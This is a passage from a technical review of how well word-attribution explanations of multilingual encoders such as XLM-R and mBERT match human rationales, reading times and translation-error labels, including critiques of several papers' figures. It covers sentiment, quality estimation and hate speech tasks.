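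Neither attribution method is clearly better. SHAP has a higher AUC than LIME (68.5 against 66.0) but a lower rank-biased overlap (49.5 against 51.1). Agreement averages 60.2 on XLM-R and 57.3 on mBERT, although the caption of the paper's results table states that mBERT generally aligns better with people.

The paper also reports that accuracy and agreement are only weakly related, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.15. It doesn't specify the data points, which may be individual sentences. Across the 24 combinations of model, training data and test language, average agreement and accuracy correlate at about 0.7, or about 0.9 without the models trained on all three languages. One reason for these higher correlations may be that the agreement scores cover all 250 sentences and so, as with CoS-E, include explanations of wrong predictions.

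### "A deep and meaningful film"

Jørgensen and colleagues use one sentence and its translations, "En dyb og meningsfuld film" and "Un film profondo e significativo", to illustrate how explanations can differ between languages.

| Word | English | Danish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / En / Un | 2.34 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| deep / dyb / profondo | 1.69 | 0.79 | 1.72 |
| and / og / e | 2.70 | 0.67 | 1.79 |
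| meaningful / meningsfuld / significativo | 1.92 | 2.32 | 1.43 |
| film | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The two highest-scoring words in English are "and" and "A", which carry no sentiment, while in Danish they are the two adjectives. The English scores have a rank correlation of 0.2 with the Danish scores and 0.6 with the Italian scores, using the same measure as Zaman and Belinkov's translation test.

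If annotators highlighted "deep and meaningful" in each language, the AUC would be 67% in English and 100% in Danish and Italian. English would therefore score lowest on this sentence, although it scores highest on average. The order would also change if annotators left out the connective. Annotators often include connectives because they highlight whole phrases, so a method can lose points for ignoring a word that only joins two others.

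### The same sentences with generative models

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, gave the corpus to four generative models and asked them to name the words behind their own answers. For correct answers, agreement with annotators (Cohen's kappa) was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, but it was lower for Mistral in Danish (0.32) and Italian (0.31) and for Gemma 3 in Danish (0.33). Both models had a macro F1 of at least 94% in these languages, so accurate classification again did not guarantee high agreement.

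Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness by erasing words. The words the models named were at least as faithful as those people had highlighted. The original study of mBERT and XLM-R did not include this kind of test.

### Reading times in 13 languages

Researchers can use eye-tracking to estimate word importance without annotation. A camera records how long a reader's eyes rest on each word, and a longer time is treated as a sign of greater importance. *Every word counts* (Brandl and Hollenstein, 2022) uses MECO, a corpus in which native speakers of 13 languages read 12 short encyclopedic texts in their own language. Most also read 12 English texts.

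For each reader and sentence, the study calculated the Spearman correlation between each word's share of the reading time and its attention weight, then averaged the results. The weights come from the first layer of mBERT, XLM-R and mT5 (a multilingual encoder-decoder model), averaged over attention heads. The models were not fine-tuned for a task, so the weights don't explain any classification.

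| Readers' language | mBERT, own language | XLM-R, own language | mT5, own language | XLM-R, English texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Russian | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Estonian | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Hebrew | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Spanish | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| German | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
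| Turkish | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Norwegian | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Korean | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.35 | – |
| Dutch | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Italian | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

English has the lowest correlation for all three models, even though it has the most training text. The correlations for XLM-R range from 0.35 to 0.45 when all groups read the same English texts, compared with 0.37 to 0.66 when each group reads texts in its own language. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the languages and texts, with less from differences between groups of readers.

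The paper concludes that native reading matches attention less well than second-language reading. This is true of the English texts, where native speakers have the lowest correlation. But every group in MECO that read texts in both its own language and English has a higher correlation in its own language, on all three models.

Readers who skip more words match mBERT's attention less well (a correlation of −0.41 for own-language texts and −0.34 for English ones). Among readers of the English texts, those with higher vocabulary test scores also match it less well (−0.42), probably because skilled readers skip more. A closer match to attention therefore does not show that a reader has judged the words better, so reading time is a doubtful standard for explanations. MECO has since grown to 22 languages and 1,189 readers, according to *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), so a wider comparison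 is now possible.

### Single-language BERT models and mBERT

Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, compared mBERT with single-language BERT models in English, Dutch, German and Russian. They averaged reading times over all readers before comparing them with four measures of word importance:

- attention in the first layer
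- attention in the last layer
- attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much can flow from later layers back to each input word
- saliency, which hides one word and measures how strongly the model's score for the correct word depends on each of the others, using the length of the gradient

Saliency, first-layer attention and attention flow correlate strongly with reading times in all four languages, while last-layer attention correlates less. The highest correlations are about 0.8 in German and 0.5 in Russian, Dutch and an English novel. For first-layer attention and attention flow, single-language models have somewhat higher correlations than multilingual ones. The difference for first-layer attention is between 0.11 and 0.17 in Dutch and English. In Russian, however, mBERT does better.

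The choice of text seems to matter more than the language. Dutch and English readers of the same novel gave similar results, while English film reviews and Wikipedia articles gave different ones. The German texts come from science textbooks, so the high German correlation may be due to the material.

### How much word length and frequency explain

People spend longer on long words and less time on common ones. In German, word length alone has a correlation of 0.85 with reading time, slightly higher than any model's. In Russian, the correlation is 0.61, compared with 0.5 for the models.

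Morger and colleagues also used regression to measure how much of the variation in reading time each factor explains (R²). The table gives the results for mBERT.

| Texts | Length and frequency | First-layer attention | Attention, length and frequency | Saliency | Saliency, length and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch novel | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| English novel | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
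| English reviews and Wikipedia | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| German textbooks | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Russian sentences | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

In Russian, mBERT's attention predicts reading times hardly better than word length and frequency alone. In the other languages, attention seems to add a great deal, but sentence length probably inflates these figures. The reading times in each sentence are scaled to add up to 1, and attention weights behave similarly, so an average word gets a share of about 0.20 in a five-word sentence and 0.02 in a fifty-word one, in both the human and the model data. A regression over words from many sentences would therefore find a strong relationship even if attention within each sentence were random.

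Two results support this explanation. First, last-layer attention explains as much as first-layer attention in the regression (0.60 for both on the English novel), although it matches readers less well within sentences. Second, the Russian sentences, where attention explains least, have 5 to 13 words, while those in the novel have up to 69. The correlations within sentences are therefore better evidence than the regression.

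Morger and colleagues state in an appendix that their comparison shows how well these measures mimic human behaviour and says nothing about faithfulness.

### Models trained to predict reading times

An earlier study suggests that multilingual training helps when there is little eye-tracking data. In *Multilingual Language Models Predict Human Reading Behavior*, Hollenstein, Pirovano and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models to predict eight eye-movement measures. XLM, a predecessor of XLM-R trained on 100 languages, scored 86.6 out of 100 in German and 94.7 in Russian. The single-language BERT models scored 78.4 and 78.7, and mBERT scored slightly lower. But the test sets held only about five German and seven Russian sentences, 5% of the 97 and 144 in the data.

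*Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) used the internal vectors of mGPT, a multilingual generative model, to predict reading times in five languages. It compared these vectors with surprisal, a measure of how unlikely a word is according to the model. The best predictor varied strongly with the language and the stage of reading. This method tests what information a model contains, which can include information the model doesn't use for a given classification.

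### Reading times as a way to rank attribution methods

Reading times may still be useful for comparing methods. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used webcam recordings of people searching an English, Spanish or German text for the answer to a question. They fine-tuned four multilingual encoders on the same task: mBERT, a distilled mBERT, XLM-R base and XLM-R large. They ranked five explanation methods by agreement with reading times and, separately, by agreement with the marked answers. The methods were first-layer attention, last-layer attention, attention rollout, input-times-gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation.

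The rankings of explanation methods by agreement with reading times and with marked answers correlated significantly in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and language, at between 0.52 and 0.97. They differed mainly on first-layer attention, which did better against reading times than against marked answers. The webcams used to measure reading times are imprecise, and only 19 people took part in German.

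The explanation method that agreed best with human data on XLM-R base did not always do so on XLM-R large. On the smaller models, gradient-based methods generally agreed best with the marked answers. On XLM-R large, first-layer attention tended to agree best with both the marked answers and the reading times, and agreement was generally lower. Each model had fewer than 1,000 training examples per language, so the large model may have learned the task differently.

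## Finding translation errors by explaining XLM-R

A quality estimation model takes a sentence and its machine translation and predicts how good the translation is, without using a correct version. If the model bases its score on errors, an attribution method should highlight the mistranslated words, which annotators can mark for comparison. Attributions on XLM-R identify these words better than chance, but not as well as models trained to mark errors. The attributions are less accurate on language pairs for which the quality estimation model had no training data.

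### How the test works

*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumorjn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Romanian sentence that means "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians". The machine translation was "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", and most annotators marked "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal" as errors. None of these words is wrong by itself. "Austria" is an error only because the source mentions Austrians, so the model has to compare text in two languages to find it.

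In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2022) fine-tuned XLM-R base to score translations into English from Romanian, Estonian and Nepali. The model takes the source and the translation as one text, joined by a separator. It was trained on human ratings from 0 to 100. On test data, its scores correlate with the human ratings at 0.84 for Romanian and 0.66 for Estonian and Nepali.

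Professional translators had also corrected each translation, and a word counts as wrong if they changed it. These labels are rough. In the example above, they mark every word as wrong, because the translator moved the date to the front and the comparison program doesn't recognise when words have moved. The researchers therefore tested on sentences rated below 70, which should all contain real errors. The labels mark 35% of the words in these sentences as wrong for Romanian, 36% for Estonian and 66% for Nepali.

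The study compares four attribution methods: LIME, integrated gradients, attention averaged over heads, and the information bottleneck. LIME deletes words from the input, while the other three work on the vectors inside the network. The information bottleneck adds as much noise to a layer's vectors as it can while preserving the prediction, and gives high scores to positions that tolerate little noise.

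Four measures compare the resulting rankings with the labels. Suppose a method ranks the example's ten words in the order "withdrawal", "August", "Austria", "in" and then the rest, and the errors are the three words that annotators marked.

- Top-word accuracy is 1, because the first word is an error.
- Recall at top K, where K is the number of errors, is 0.67, because two of the first three words are errors.
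- AUC is 0.90, because 19 of the 21 possible pairs of a wrong and a correct word are in the right order.
- Average precision is the mean of the precision at each error (1, 2/3 and 3/4), which is 0.81.

### Results for Romanian, Estonian and Nepali

The table gives AUC and top-word accuracy. The supervised model is another XLM-R base, trained on the word labels. A further comparison uses the translation system's probabilities, ranking less probable words as more likely errors.

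| Method | AUC, Romanian | AUC, Estonian | AUC, Nepali | Top word, Romanian | Top word, Estonian | Top word, Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
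| Translation system's probabilities | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Supervised model | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

(A 2021 preprint of the paper prints LIME's scores in the row labelled "Random".)

Integrated gradients and attention do best overall. In Romanian, the word that integrated gradients ranks first is an error 84% of the time, close to the supervised model's 88%. The figure for Nepali is 91%, which is less impressive because a random word would be an error 62% of the time.

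The best attribution method is 0.09 AUC behind the supervised model in Romanian, 0.13 in Nepali and 0.18 in Estonian. Fomicheva and colleagues note that the gap is smallest where the sentence scores are most accurate. But accuracy can't be the only factor, because the Estonian and Nepali models predict ratings equally well and still have different gaps.

Word splitting may raise the attribution methods' AUC. The researchers give each word the highest score among its subwords, which favours words with many subwords. Names and rare words tend to have more subwords and are probably also harder to translate. Ranking words by their number of subwords would show how much of the AUC comes from word splitting, but the study has no such baseline.

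The researchers also trained models to predict how much correction a translation needed instead of its rating. They report that explanations are more accurate for the models trained on ratings. Their tables support this for most methods in Romanian and Nepali, but in Estonian all four methods do better on the model trained on corrections. For example, attention's AUC in Estonian is 0.69 on that model and 0.63 on the one trained on ratings.

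### Attribution at different layers

All the scores for integrated gradients, attention and the information bottleneck come from layer 10 of the network's 12 layers. The researchers compared layers on separate development data and found that layers 9 to 11 worked best for every language pair and method. Choosing a layer this way presumably requires some word labels, though far fewer than training a supervised model.

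Late layers have an advantage because they can reflect a comparison with the source, whereas the embedding of "Austria" is the same whether the word is right or wrong. But attribution at layer 10 explains only how the last two layers use their input. By then, each vector also contains information from other words, so a high score can locate an error but doesn't show which input words led to the prediction.

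The researchers also built an artificial task with known errors. For training, they took 10,000 correct Spanish–English translations and inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped words in half of them. XLM-R learned to detect the altered sentences almost perfectly (F1 of 0.97). As with real translations, the wrong words received higher attributions in the later layers. The Spanish words received very little attribution, probably because scrambled English is easy to recognise without the source. In real Estonian translations, the source words also received substantial attributions, so the model seems to use both languages.

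### The Eval4NLP shared task

The 2021 competition used better labels. Three or four annotators rated each translation and highlighted the words that explained their rating, and a majority vote decided which words counted as errors. This method marked 13% of the words in the Romanian–English translations as errors, compared with 22% for labels based on corrections to the same data. Annotators' agreement on the translated words (Cohen's kappa) was 0.67 for Romanian–English, 0.59 for Russian–German, 0.55 for German–Chinese and 0.45 for Estonian–English.

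Participants could train their systems on rated translations for Estonian–English and Romanian–English, but had none for Russian–German or German–Chinese. The table shows AUC on the translated words for some systems.

| System | Word labels used in training | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | Synthetic | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
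| IST-Unbabel, supervised | Human | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| IST-Unbabel | None | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| HeyTUDa | None | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| SHAP baseline | None | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| LIME baseline | None | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Random baseline | None | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

NICT-Kyoto won on three of the four pairs. It made its own training labels by translating texts that had human translations and marking the words that differed. The IST-Unbabel system that used no word labels is the best evidence for attribution. It explains models built on XLM-R and a similar encoder, RemBERT, by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to.

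HeyTUDa combined several attribution methods but did little better than the baselines. In Romanian, its sentence scores correlated with human ratings at 0.90, the same as IST-Unbabel's, so a weaker quality model doesn't explain the difference. The organisers suggest that HeyTUDa did worse because it computed gradients at the embedding layer.

Explanations identified translation errors less accurately on the unseen pairs. The average AUC of IST-Unbabel's attention method fell from 0.85 on the two pairs with training data to 0.72 on the others, and HeyTUDa's fell from 0.67 to 0.53, barely above chance. But IST-Unbabel's supervised system fell further, from 0.93 to 0.76, so the problem is not specific to attribution. NICT-Kyoto scored 0.93 on Russian–German, so the annotated errors there were not unusually hard to find.

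The quality models were worse on the unseen pairs. IST-Unbabel's sentence scores correlated with human ratings at 0.64 for Russian–German and 0.33 for German–Chinese, compared with 0.82 and 0.90 for the other two pairs. Even a perfect attribution method would have trouble finding errors by explaining a model that barely detects bad translations. The target language may also matter, since neither unseen pair translates into English. Azadi, Faili and Dousti (2022), in *Mismatching-Aware Unsupervised Translation Quality Estimation For Low-Resource Languages*, attribute part of the success of supervised models on unseen pairs to those pairs having the same target language as the training data, English.

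### What a missed error means

An attribution method can fail to mark an error even if it describes the model correctly. Deleting "Austria" from the example leaves "Serbian troops started pursuing on 20 August in withdrawal", which is still a bad translation. A good quality model should give both versions a low score, so LIME would assign the word little importance. Heyen and colleagues raised a similar problem with neutral sentence pairs. On Russian–German, LIME's AUC of 0.40 means that deleting a wrong word tended to lower the predicted quality more than deleting a correct one.

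Attention has an AUC of 0.79 on the Romanian model, so the model must distinguish many of the errors from correct words in some way. LIME's AUC of 0.54 on the same model is therefore not evidence that the model ignores the errors. But attention's success doesn't prove that the errors lower the model's score, since the model could be responding to something that often accompanies them.

Word frequency is one candidate. Fomicheva and colleagues found that the words with the highest attributions are the rarest in the translation system's training data when the model predicts low quality, and the most common when it predicts high quality. The model may have learned that sentences with rare words usually have worse translations. If so, a faithful method would highlight a rare word even when the translation is correct. The method would lose points on the test in those cases and gain points when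 the rare word happened to be wrong.

Other quality measures rely on cues that are clearly unrelated to correctness. Azadi and colleagues show that a score based on the similarity between XLM-R's vectors for the source and the translation gives a perfect 1 to an untranslated copy of the source. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) shows, using specially designed test sets, that fluent text with an irrelevant meaning can still mislead current systems.

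Neither study tried correcting one word at a time, which would help distinguish a bad explanation method from a model that uses other cues. If changing "Austria" to "the Austrians" raises the predicted quality, the model was sensitive to the error, and a method that gave the word a low score missed it. If the prediction stays the same, the model must have relied on something else. The translators' corrections could be used for this test, and the corrected sentences would be more natural than sentences with deleted words.

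Annotators can also miss errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares a more thorough marking procedure with the annotations from WMT, the annual conference on machine translation. The thorough annotators found 90% of the errors in the WMT annotations, while the WMT annotations covered only 21% of the errors the thorough annotators found. A word that an attribution method seems to highlight by mistake may therefore be a real error.

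### Error marking in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly train or prompt models to mark errors directly. xCOMET, an encoder built on the XL and XXL versions of XLM-R, is trained on human annotations to predict a quality score and the location of each error. It was the baseline in the 2025 WMT competition, where every participant used a large language model. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 to write out each error with its severity and category. If the wrong words appear more than once in the translation, the model adds neighbouring words to identify which occurrence is the error.

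None of these systems came close to human performance on average. Lavie and colleagues measured the character-level overlap between predicted and human error spans (F1, in percent). GemSpanEval had the highest average, at 13.5, followed by the larger xCOMET at 12.6. A second human annotator averaged about 40 on the 14 language pairs that had one. The paper reports this average as 47.48, but its figures for the individual pairs average 39.98. Human scores ranged from 12 for English–Japanese to 93 for English–Maasai, where annotators often marked whole passages as wrong.

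Encoders remained competitive in 2026. In *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DCSQE, a version of XLM-R large trained on 500,000 synthetic examples. On Chinese–English, its F1 was 0.277, compared with 0.206 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 found 71% of the annotated errors but also marked much more text that annotators had left unmarked. The researchers' own 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained for the task, reached 0.292. *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* also reports using fine-tuned encoders to mark errors in dialectal Arabic, with only about 1,100 training sentences.

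Prompting requires no training data. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini to check each translation three times, once for unnatural language with the source hidden, once for errors of meaning with the source visible, and once for inconsistent names and terms across the whole document.

Fomicheva and colleagues turned to attribution because word labels were scarce and expensive. Many more labels now exist, with *In the Blind* (2026) counting 561,481 marked errors in the human evaluation for WMT's 2026 conference. But *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that training on human labels alone was only slightly better than no such training, possibly because annotators were inconsistent, so its developers used labels from a strong language model instead.

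Attribution seems to have almost disappeared from this task. None of the evaluation entries in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page mentions it in the title. Researchers still apply attribution to translation models themselves. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) fed attribution scores from one translation model into the attention layers of another and measured whether the second model's translations improved. The translations improved for all three language pairs when the scores came from the Marian-MT model.

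## Explaining hate speech and court judgment classifiers in several languages

Studies of hate speech and court judgment classifiers report explanation scores that vary widely between languages, but much of the variation comes from text length and test design. Comparisons within one language are more informative. In Swiss court cases, explanations of XLM-R agreed with legal experts slightly more than explanations of single-language models did, although XLM-R predicted the judgments less accurately.

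### Marked words in Telugu, Hindi and English posts

In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) collected human rationales for 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts. The Hindi and English posts come from Twitter. The Telugu posts are YouTube comments originally written in Latin letters, which the researchers converted to Telugu script by machine. Three annotators per language marked the words that made a post hateful and left harmless posts unmarked. For a Hindi post that translates as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark", the human rationale contains the words for "feels offended", "dogs" and "bark".

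Agreement between annotators was 61–80% in the first rounds. After more guidance and a second round of marking, kappa was 0.81 in Telugu, 0.83 in Hindi and 0.85 in English. These values are higher than those in the Danish and Italian highlight corpus, but the extra guidance may have taught annotators to mark alike. If the calculation includes harmless posts, their unmarked words also make agreement easier.

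The researchers fine-tuned XLM-R and MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages, and explained both with LIME and a method of their own. Their method scores a word by the runs of one, two and three words (n-grams) that contain it:

$$E_t = \sum_{n=1}^{3} w_n \frac{1}{N_t^{(n)}} \sum_{g \ni t} |f(x) - f(g)|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the whole post, $f(g)$ is its output for n-gram $g$, and $N_t^{(n)}$ is the number of n-grams of length $n$ that contain word $t$. The weights $w_n$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

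As printed, the formula seems to rank the wrong words highest. Suppose the output is 3 for a hateful post, 2.5 for the insult alone and −1 for "the" alone. The two words differ from the full post's output by 0.5 and 4, so "the" would rank above the insult. The method agrees with annotators better than LIME does, so the code probably deletes each n-gram instead of testing it alone.

The table shows the results before any training on rationales. Higher is better for token F1 and comprehensiveness, and lower is better for sufficiency.

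| Language | Method | Token F1, XLM-R | Comprehensiveness, XLM-R | Sufficiency, XLM-R | Token F1, MuRIL | Comprehensiveness, MuRIL | Sufficiency, MuRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | LIME | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Telugu | N-grams | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Hindi | LIME | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Hindi | N-grams | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
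| English | LIME | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| English | N-grams | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

The n-gram method has a higher token F1 than LIME for both encoders in all three languages, both before and after training on rationales. The ranking of the two methods therefore transfers across these languages, but the size of the difference varies, from about 0.1 in Hindi to at most 0.02 in Telugu and English.

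### Five words from a short post and a long one

Telugu explanations appear to be the most plausible, but this may be because the Telugu posts are very short and the researchers always take the five top-scoring tokens as the rationale. The estimates in the next table are approximate because they are based on average lengths and count each token as a word.

| | Telugu | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|---|
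| Words per post | 6.5 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| Words marked by annotators | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Share of the post in five words | 77% | 27% | 26% |
| Token F1 of five random words | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Highest possible token F1 with five words | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Token F1 of LIME on XLM-R | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

LIME's Telugu score is the highest of the three but below the estimate for random words. For posts with fewer than ten words, the researchers use only half the words during training. If they also did this when scoring, random words would get about 0.51, the same as LIME. In Hindi and English, LIME does better than chance, but by only 17% and 26%, respectively, of the distance from chance to the highest possible score.

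Text length also affects the faithfulness scores. Comprehensiveness for LIME on XLM-R is almost the same in all three languages, but the test masks three quarters of an average Telugu post and only about a quarter of a Hindi or English one. Random deletions would probably do much more damage in Telugu, but the study has no random baseline to show how much.

XLM-R's sufficiency is 0.73 in Hindi and 0.12 in English. Length can't explain the gap, because the posts are about equally long in both languages. The mix of labels may be one reason, since 34% of the Hindi posts are hateful, compared with 59% of the English ones. If a model defaults to the more common label when most of a post is masked, the hateful label's probability would fall more for hateful posts in Hindi than in English. Rescaling by the output for an empty text, as Zhao and Aletras do, would help correct for this.

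### Training models to match human rationales

Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) used human rationales to change the models themselves in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*. They trained RoBERTa base on about 20,000 English posts from *HateXplain* (2020), the first hate speech dataset with marked words. For XLM-R base, they used BullySent, about 6,400 posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Both models classify posts as harmful or harmless.

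For harmful posts, training adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i r_i \log\frac{r_i}{e_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is word $i$'s share of the human marks and $e_i$ is its share of the attribution scores. If the human rationale has two equally weighted words, each has a share of 0.5. The penalty is 0.92 for an explanation that gives them 0.4 and 0.1, and zero for one that gives each 0.5.

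The researchers trained a separate model for each of four attribution methods. They then selected rationales in two ways, by taking a fixed number of top-scoring words or every word scoring above a threshold. Prediction drop measures the same thing as comprehensiveness.

| Posts | Method | Token F1, top words | Token F1, threshold | Prediction drop, top words | Prediction drop, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
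| English | LIME | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| English | Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English | Input-times-gradient | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| English | Attention | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Hinglish | LIME | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Hinglish | Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Hinglish | Input-times-gradient | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
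| Hinglish | Attention | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Attention explanations match human ones best in English, and LIME explanations do in Hinglish. However, the paper's appendix contradicts the Hinglish result, describing attention as the best match on both datasets and LIME as having the lowest overlap.

Integrated gradients produces the largest drop on both datasets, but in Hinglish only when a threshold determines which words are removed. When a fixed number of words is removed there, input-times-gradient produces a much larger drop. The paper doesn't report how many words exceed the threshold. A low threshold could remove most of a post, and a large drop would then be little evidence of the explanation's quality.

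Qureshi and colleagues' scores hardly support their conclusion that training with gradients or attention generalises well across languages. Attention's token F1 falls from 0.58 in English to 0.21 in Hinglish, and its prediction drop falls from 0.64 to 0.30. The language may not be the cause, because the posts, annotators and encoder also change. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ changes too, from 5 in English to 0.05 in Hinglish, because the researchers chose the values that gave the best classification. XLM-R was therefore trained much less strongly to match the human rationales than RoBERTa was.

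The main table also has no explanation scores for models trained without the penalty, so it can't show that explanations improved in either language. It does show small gains in classification, with the best F1 rising from 0.82 to 0.84 in English and from 0.83 to 0.85 in Hinglish. Training XLM-R on both datasets, with and without the penalty, would be a better test of transfer.

### Scores before and after training on rationales

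Rehman and colleagues do report scores before and after such training. Their penalty applies to attention, which they calculate from the similarity between each token's final vector and that of the start-of-text marker. The table shows XLM-R's results with LIME.

| Measure | Telugu, before | Telugu, after | Hindi, before | Hindi, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
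| Accuracy | 79.3% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| Token F1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Agreement with people improves most in English and hardly at all in Hindi. MuRIL shows the same pattern. Part of the difference may be that the English data has nearly twice as many hateful posts as the Hindi data, and only hateful posts have marked words to learn from. The paper does not report variation between training runs.

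Comprehensiveness and sufficiency improve in all three languages after training, although LIME itself does not change. If Edin and colleagues are right, the improvement may mean only that XLM-R now relies more heavily on a few words.

The complete X-MuTeST system adds a second round of training, in which the n-gram method chooses the target words. It also adds words that the generative model Llama 3.1 labels as hateful. This raises token F1 to 0.62 in Telugu, 0.43 in Hindi and 0.51 in English. But Llama's choices don't show how the encoder made its prediction. The combined list can also contain more than five words, and removing more words tends to lower the encoder's confidence further.

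Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, used a penalty to train one of BERT's attention heads to match human rationales. Each layer has several heads, which calculate separate attention weights. The researchers used English BERT on the HateXplain posts and BERTimbau, a Portuguese BERT, on 7,000 Instagram comments. In English, token F1 rose from 0.12 without the penalty to 0.65 with it.

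This gain looks larger than it is because it is measured from an untrained head, which wouldn't be expected to pick out hateful words. The paper also quotes a token F1 of 0.50 for the attention of an ordinary BERT. That BERT has a slightly higher area under the precision-recall curve than the trained head (0.778 against 0.753) and slightly higher comprehensiveness (0.447 against 0.417), although its sufficiency is worse. Training can apparently move one head's attention onto the words people mark without making the prediction depend more on them.

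Eilertsen and colleagues also list earlier results on the Portuguese comments for mBERT, a multilingual model, and BERTimbau, a single-language one. Neither model has consistently better explanations. With LIME, both have a token F1 of 0.67, and with SHAP, mBERT scores 0.69 and BERTimbau 0.68. Comprehensiveness is higher for BERTimbau with LIME (0.91 against 0.88) but higher for mBERT with SHAP (0.93 against 0.85).

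The results also depend on how researchers combine the annotators' marks. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the attention training with two kinds of target: words that a majority of annotators had marked and words that any annotator had marked. In English, token F1 was 0.65 with the majority targets and 0.61 with the any-annotator targets. In Portuguese, the scores were 0.75 and 0.56. Qureshi and colleagues count words that any annotator marked, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues use the majority, so their scores on the HateXplain posts are not directly comparable.

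### Expert annotation of Swiss court judgments

In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) studied models that read the facts of an appeal to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court and predict whether the court approves or dismisses it. The full dataset has about 50,000 cases in German, 31,000 in French and 4,000 in Italian. More than three quarters end in dismissal. The cases are not translations of one another.

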